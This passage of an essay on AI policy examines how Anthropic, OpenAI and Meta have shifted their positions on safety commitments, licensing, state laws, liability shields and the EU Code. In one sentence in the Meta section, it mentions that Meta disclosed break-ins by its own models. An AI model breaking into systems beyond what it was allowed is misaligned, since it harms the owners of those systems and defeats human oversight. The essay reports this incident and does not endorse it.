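Anthropic's clearest failure is in its own conduct. It had asked California to rely largely on safety plans that companies write for themselves, and its own plan promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable, whatever competitors did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But Anthropic conceded that this situation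 "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that developers be able to show that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal them. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, but it says it will extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. Its new goals for safety research and security are "not hard commitments", though it will publicly grade its progress towards them.

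The revision weakens Anthropic's 2024 argument, since a state that relied on the company's promises would have lost an important one within two years. But a problem that no company can solve alone is also a standard reason for binding rules, and Anthropic draws that conclusion. In 2024, it asked that California not be allowed to challenge a weak plan in court before any harm occurred. It now writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. A company that merely wanted fewer constraints would not have needed to invite that judgement.

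OpenAI's Sam Altman reversed his position on licences between 2023 and 2025 as the mood of the Senate changed, although he had originally tied the need for them to growing capability. It is unclear from this which position was strategic. OpenAI may have wanted licences in 2023 and later been afraid to press for them, or it may have proposed them so that people would listen to it, which Broockman lists among the common reasons for overstating support.

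OpenAI accepts checks within the company. Lehane writes that its Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it more widely. The remaining dispute is over who makes the final decision. Since June 2026, OpenAI has proposed compulsory government testing that leaves this decision to the developer, so its objection to licences could now be a design critique. OpenAI could say which changes would win its support for the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release.

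**OpenAI on state laws.** A company can favor regulation by one level of government with little risk of being regulated if that level is unlikely to act. Before the New Deal, according to Hacker and Pierson, employers fought national social legislation, while the fear of losing business to other states kept state laws weak. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI favored regulation by Congress, which had passed no AI safety law, and warned California that talent might leave. It did not identify a provision the legislature could have fixed.

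By September 2026, Lehane was urging states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted. That condition is definite, and OpenAI has endorsed several state bills under it. But it opposed independent evaluation of models in Massachusetts, which would have been stricter than the audits it supported. Lehane also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but while that bill was pending, OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. Its later support doesn't show what the company wanted in 2025.

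OpenAI defended the Illinois liability shield by arguing for a uniform approach across states, but the shield would have made state rules less uniform. Two law professors criticised the bill. It also lacked the certification that Dean Ball had included in a similar proposal before he joined OpenAI.

OpenAI later backed a bill without a shield and disclaimed any "blanket" safe harbour, but it did not explain the change. It may have reconsidered or seen that the shield would not pass. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating what standard of care it would accept for a catastrophe.

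**Meta on the EU Code.** Meta had a fair point that the Code went beyond the AI Act, at least on outside testing. But when Joel Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign, he named no clause, offered no alternative and did not say what would change the company's mind. Meta had also opposed SB 1047, and it lobbied against SB 53, then called it a positive step once it was law. In 2026, it signed the voluntary White House Accord and disclosed break-ins by its own models, which California did not require it to do. Meta has tended to accept voluntary measures and resist binding ones until they pass.

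Meta's refusal to sign the Code may not mean that it opposes all regulation. Meta is still bound by the Act and has not said that it rejects the Act's four safety duties. It has also released the weights of many of its models, which makes some safety rules harder to follow. Even so, Meta could list the clauses it wants removed and sign the Code once they are gone.
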